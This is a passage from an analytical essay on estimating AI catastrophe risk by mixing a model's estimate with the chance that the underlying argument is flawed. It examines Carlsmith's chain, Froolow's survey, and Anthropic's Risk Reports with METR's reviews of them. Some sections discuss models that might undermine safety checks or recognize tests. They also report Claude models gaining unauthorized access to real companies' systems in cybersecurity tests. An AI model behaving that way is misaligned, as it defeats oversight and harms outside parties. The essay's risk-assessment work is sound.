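The closest published attempt at a mixture for AI risk is an interactive model from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that researchers who study AI catastrophes usually handle doubt about a scenario's structure by discussing it or describing several scenarios, without assigning probabilities.

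Users of the MTAIR model start by giving their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps. They can compare these with the answers of researchers whom the grant-maker Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median result is about 9%. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept the six-step breakdown, and the model has no figure for them, so the median leaves out the people with the strongest doubts about it.

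Users next rate how strongly outside views alone support a catastrophe, from 0 for no risk to 1 for certain catastrophe. These views compare AI with other cases instead of tracing how a disaster would unfold. Finally, users choose how much weight to give the chain. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so a weight of 3 makes the chain count three times as much. Participants at a workshop on the model thought the default settings gave the outside view too little influence and suggested equal weights.

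An ordinary weighted average with equal weights gives the same result as a q of 50%. With 9% from the chain and 1% from the outside view, both give 5%. But a weight of one half doesn't mean that the chain has a 50% chance of being sound. A person with two thermometers might average their readings equally while believing that both work. The weights can also change for reasons unrelated to soundness. Finding a much better reference class for AI would justify giving the outside view more weight, without changing the probability that the chain is sound.

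Statisticians who average forecasting models sometimes use probabilities as weights. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes one method that weights each model by the probability that it is correct, given past data, and another that weights each forecast by the probability that it is the best of those available. Only the first weight resembles P(sound), since the best of several forecasts can still be badly wrong. Both methods need a record of past performance, which nobody has for models of AI takeover.

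The outside view isn't quite the same as f either. MTAIR discusses five comparisons. Two bear directly on how likely a catastrophe is: the analogy with a more intelligent species displacing another, and how surprising it would be to live in the most important century in history. The other three concern people's record in predicting human extinction, the long-term future and the effects of new technology, and that record bears mainly on q.

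Someone who includes that record in the outside view can easily count it twice. Suppose a user starts with 9% from the chain, 5% from the outside view and weights of 3 to 1, which gives 8%. The user then reads about the many failed predictions of futurists and switches to equal weights, which lowers the result to 7%. If the user also cuts the outside view to 1% because of the same failures, the result falls to 5%. The user needs a separate reason for that second cut, because failed forecasts don't reduce the risk itself.

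The outside view also stays the same whatever is wrong with the chain, but f depends on which flaws are likely. MTAIR's builders mention sleepwalk bias, the habit of predicting disasters as though nobody will react to the warnings. If this is the most likely flaw in Carlsmith's chain, learning that the chain is flawed is reassuring, and f should be lower than if the most likely flaw were a missing route to disaster.

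Some decompositions have a term for outcomes outside the main chain, and it is easy to mistake this for a fallback. Let E be a permanent existential outcome, such as extinction, and C a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the risk like this:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term covers cases such as people gradually and permanently losing power without any single catastrophe. Leaving it out means assuming its probability is zero. Both terms describe things that could happen, and the same analyst estimates both, so both belong in m. If they are 4% and 2%, then m is 6%. The analyst might still be wrong about either. If q is 30% and f is 1%, the mixture is 4.5%.

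### Making each step less certain

Another way to allow for error is to replace each probability in the chain with a spread of possible values. For example, a step might be given a value that is probably between 20% and 60%, instead of exactly 40%. This allows for wrong numbers but keeps the six steps and the multiplication. Even wide spreads don't account for a route to disaster that the chain leaves out, so q still has to include doubt about the structure.

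*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by the pseudonymous Froolow, applies this method to a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Froolow asked them about six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and multiplying them gives a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation multiplied six answers, one for each step, each from a randomly chosen respondent. The essay's headline result is a risk of 1.6%, and more than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%.

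The MTAIR model produces a similar drop. Its builders started with Carlsmith's probabilities and gradually made each one less certain. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely changed.

Two steps are enough to see why. Let x and y be the uncertain probabilities of the two steps, and write E[x] for the mean of x. Then

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together, and zero if they are independent. If both steps have a probability of exactly 50%, the risk is 25%. If each step's probability is instead equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the other, the risk has a 25% chance of being 4%, a 50% chance of being 16%, and a 25% chance of being 64%. The median risk is then only 16%, which looks safer, but the mean is still 25% because the less common high result offsets the low ones.

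If the risk is equally likely to be any of those four figures, a person's probability of catastrophe should be the mean of the four, for the same reason that the mixture is an average. The median doesn't measure how likely the catastrophe is.

The median can also move either way. If x and y are the probabilities of two conditions that humanity needs for *survival*, the same spread lowers the median chance of survival to 16% and so raises the median risk from 75% to 84%. MTAIR's builders point out that greater uncertainty then seems to make the world more dangerous. The mean risk stays at 75%.

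Froolow borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when there should apparently be many civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know the chance that the number of other civilizations is zero, and a wider spread of uncertainty raises that chance even if the average stays the same. For example, if our galaxy has a 90% chance of containing no other civilization and a 10% chance of containing a million, the average is 100,000, but we are probably alone in it. For AI catastrophe, the quantity being averaged is already the probability that people want, so a wider spread with the same average doesn't change the answer.

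Froolow's data match the equation. The mean of the 5,000 simulated results is 9.65%, and multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers at each step gives 9.74%, so the uncertainty made almost no difference to the mean. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% appears only because both figures are based on log-odds averages, the first within each step and the second across the finished products. Froolow treats the simulations as possible worlds, one of which is ours, and the ordinary average is the right one for that purpose.

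Positive correlation raises the mean of the product. In the example with two steps, suppose x and y are equally likely to be both 20% or both 80%, perhaps because both depend on how hard AI is to control. The product is then 4% or 64%, and its mean is 34% instead of 25%. The difference of 9 percentage points is the covariance. Drawing each answer from a different respondent removes any such correlation. When Froolow instead multiplied each person's own six answers, the mean was about 17%, nearly double the 9.65% from the shuffled answers. Froolow thought an error of this size was tolerable in an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but it matters to a reader who wants the probability of catastrophe.

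The respondents don't seem to have believed in a very low risk themselves. Multiplying each respondent's answers for the single steps and taking the log-odds average of the products gives about 2.3%, but when *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* asked them directly for the overall risk, the log-odds average was 23.2%. Perhaps some of them committed the multiple-stage fallacy when they estimated the single steps.

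Froolow mainly argues that any single average hides what matters. He compares AI risk to owning a house that has either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the best response is different in each case. This is a good reason to do research that could help us tell whether we live in a dangerous world or a safe one. But until the owner knows who wired the house, a fair insurance premium depends on the mean.

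A commenter raised a more basic objection, that Froolow had treated the numbers as uncertain but kept the model's structure fixed. When disaster requires every step in a chain, a few respondents who give low answers greatly reduce the estimated risk. The commenter expected the same survey to produce a far higher estimate if the chain listed conditions for survival instead, and thought that estimate would be just as misleading. A better analysis would average the results of several models with different structures, weighting each by how good the model seemed.

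Froolow replied that doubt about the model's structure deserved an essay of its own. He had looked for other models with explicit probabilities and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. He had also tried merging some steps, which left the overall pattern much the same. He agreed that some of his conclusions were too strong as claims about AI catastrophe in general, and limited them to the kind he had studied. But he doubted that a different structure would necessarily raise the estimated risk of that kind of catastrophe.

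Merging steps tests only whether the length of the chain matters, since disaster still requires every remaining step. Averaging over several models would go further, but it would still need a fallback in case they are all flawed. Froolow's figures therefore have to enter the mixture as values of m. If m is the mean of 9.65%, q is 30% and the fallback is 5%, the result is 8.3%. The fallback should probably be higher for this survey than for Carlsmith's chain, because Froolow's respondents assumed that AGI would be invented and had no deadline for the catastrophe.

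## When AI developers conclude that the risk is low

Carlsmith's chain and Froolow's survey are about future AI systems, but developers also have to judge the models they already use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes such assessments and has so far rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low or very low. Like the safety reviews for particle colliders, these assessments are arguments for a small m, so most of the remaining risk may come from the chance that the argument is flawed.

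### Three parts of the expected harm

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. It concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model, known only as Model 2, which Anthropic keeps for its own use. For the risk from misalignment, Anthropic starts with the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behavior in these models, after subtracting whatever its safeguards would prevent. It splits this total into three parts:

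expected harm = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + deliberate engineering

The first part is misalignment that arises by accident in training and does harm through one of eight pathways on Anthropic's list, such as undermining safety research. The second is accidental misalignment that does harm in any other way. The third is misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose. Every case belongs to exactly one part, so the equation is true by definition. The blogger Mowshowitz accepts this in *Anthropic Risk Report* but doesn't know how anyone would add up the harm in practice.

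Anthropic then divides the first part by kind of misalignment. It may already know about a problem or not, and an unknown problem may affect a model's behavior in general (pervasive) or only in particular circumstances (context-dependent). The expected harm from each kind is a product:

P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is a decomposition like Carlsmith's, but Anthropic fills it in with words instead of percentages:

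| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's rating | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

A chain of verbal estimates can have the same flaws as a chain of numerical ones. In the middle row, Anthropic has to judge its safeguards in a world where pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it. Anthropic's checks have already failed in that world, so Mowshowitz thinks the safeguards would probably fail too. Rating the safeguards by how well they seem to work today ignores what the earlier steps in the chain assume. Anthropic's "somewhat" may allow for this, but Mowshowitz thinks the allowance is too small.

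### What the unlisted part leaves out

Anthropic argues that the risk from unlisted pathways is low because it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, found only these eight pathways, and has a good answer to each. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but not sufficient. Anthropic worked out its answers with these eight pathways in mind, so they are poor evidence about a pathway nobody thought of. They would be better evidence if someone else had drawn up the list after Anthropic finished its safeguards. Even then, by Laplace's rule, eight successes in eight tries would leave a 10% chance that the safeguards fail on the next pathway.

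The unlisted part belongs in the model's estimate, m, and can't replace the fallback term, qf. The same is true of the term for outcomes outside the main chain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. The unlisted part covers only omissions, such as a ninth pathway, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking it is low could be wrong. If Anthropic has underestimated the risk from one of the eight listed pathways, the listed part is too small, and neither of the other two parts corrects for that.

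Misjudging the listed pathways is a serious possibility because much of the argument depends on one claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to deliberately undermine the checks Anthropic relies on. Several later claims treat finding no sign of a problem as evidence that there is none. Suppose the chance of severe misalignment was 10% before testing. A clean result lowers it to about 0.6% if the tests would catch severe misalignment 95% of the time, but leaves it at 10% if a misaligned model would pass anyway.

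Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, just as two collider arguments fail together when they share an assumption. It also lists four limitations of its assessment. The models may be better at undermining the checks than Anthropic believes, their abilities may change suddenly with scale, they may recognize tests more often than it thinks, and some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Increasing the part of the estimate that covers unlisted pathways would be the wrong way to allow for these limitations, because none of them is a missing pathway.

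Anthropic gives no numbers for m, q or f, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the three parts correspond to a 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02% chance that the current models cause a catastrophe within a year, which makes m 0.1%. Suppose also that the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and that the risk is 2% if it is. The mixture is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%

which is nearly five times m. Doubling the unlisted part would raise the mixture only to about 0.50%, and proving that there are no unlisted pathways at all would lower it only to about 0.46%.

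### From "very low" to "low"

In the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic (2026) changed "low" to "very low" in the summary of the document that accompanied Mythos 5, to match the main text. In August it raised the rating to "low", even though it had narrowed its definition of the risk. The August definition left out some innocent mistakes by a model that Anthropic had counted in February, which on its own should have lowered the rating.

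Anthropic attributes the change to general uncertainty. It concludes from its claims that the risk from the listed pathways is very low, but rates it as low instead because it is less sure of the argument than before. It cites recent cybersecurity incidents, but thinks its arguments probably still support "very low". In terms of the mixture, Anthropic left m unchanged and raised qf. Greater doubt raised the rating, as it usually does when m is very small.

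Mowshowitz agrees that doubt about the argument would justify "low" even for a reader who accepted every claim. A simpler reason for the same rating is that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberate engineering as low, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts.

The incidents are evidence about q. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems in three cybersecurity tests. Its evaluation partner had built the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, and that a fourth incident, from January, turned up in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and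 found nothing else as severe.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed any of this until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. That counts against an argument that depends so much on Anthropic noticing problems, and it supports a higher q. The larger scan was far more thorough and found no worse behavior, which supports a somewhat lower f.

### Agreeing with the rating but not the argument

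METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed another part of the February report in May 2026. Anthropic had concluded that there was a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

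METR would probably have rejected the rating on this evidence alone, but it accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do such research by itself, and nobody had publicly reported it automating an important field. METR had in effect set q close to 1 and then estimated f from evidence outside the argument. This is a rare published example of a fallback supported by reasons, and most of those reasons hold even if the survey was flawed. The lack of public reports is the weaker evidence, since a company that had automated its research might not announce it.

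Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and reached a similar verdict. Their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who has read only the public version may therefore set q too low.

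Their review was fairly light and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution.

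METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but the redactions mean readers have to defer to METR instead of checking the argument themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

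### Limited capability as a second argument

A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals. Anthropic used this argument in a 2025 pilot report, alongside the argument that its models had no coherent dangerous goals, and considered neither sufficient alone. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's reasoning but not with its conclusion, partly because the models could do so little. Limited capability again supported the conclusion in METR's reviews of May and October 2026.

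In the mixture, this second argument lowers f. The invented fallback of 2% could come from a 5% chance that the models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe and a 40% chance that they would do so if they were, both assuming that the main argument is flawed. As models improve, the 5% rises. The table keeps m at 0.1% and the 40% unchanged:

| Chance that models are capable enough | Fallback (f) | Mixture if q = 20% | q needed to keep the mixture at 0.48% |
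|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.48% | 20% |
| 20% | 8% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 36% | 7.3% | 1.1% |

In the last row, the total risk stays the same only if the argument that the models are well behaved is almost twenty times less likely to be flawed. A company that repeats the same argument with the same care for each new model accepts more risk each time.

Anthropic described much the same dependence in February. It would consider serious harm of this kind very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. If models routinely did important technical work with little oversight, as senior employees do, it would consider such harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and the monitoring. It considered the harm at least plausible for models about as capable as its own research scientists.

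That level may not be far away. Anthropic tests its models on research problems that its staff have already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic's own description connects skill at research with the ability to cause a catastrophe, though the two aren't the same.

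The evidence for limited capability is also getting weaker. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. If a model is more capable than the tests indicate, Anthropic could be wrong about both what the model can do and whether its checks would work. So the values in the first column of the table should be higher than a general estimate of what the models can do, since they assume something has already gone wrong with the main argument.

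### Words or numbers

Anthropic has a reasonable case for giving its ratings in words. On automated research, it writes that the probabilities are hard to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. A single published figure would hide that disagreement, and readers might mistake a guess for a measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticizes how companies report risk but agrees that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

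But the words have no fixed meaning, so two people who both say "low" could have in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium" but knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large the June 2026 correction from "low" to "very low" was.

A rating in words also doesn't show which input has changed. "Increased uncertainty" could mean that Anthropic thinks its argument is more likely to be flawed, or that it expects more harm if the argument is flawed. The first would be a reason to check the argument again, while the second would be a reason to strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the models may do, even if the argument looked as good as before. When Anthropic and METR both say "low", that word doesn't show how much more METR relies on limited capability, a difference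 that determines what each should say about the next model.

Cotra complains that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that others could verify or refute. Stating q and f would be a step in that direction. The methods engineers use for safety cases could provide a rough q, and a developer could avoid false precision by giving both inputs as ranges. With m at 0.1%, a q between 10% and 30% and an f between 0.5% and 5% would put the risk between 0.14% and about 1.6%. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, and the range is wide. But an outside reviewer could dispute either end of it, and the developer would have to explain why the same f still applied to a more capable model.
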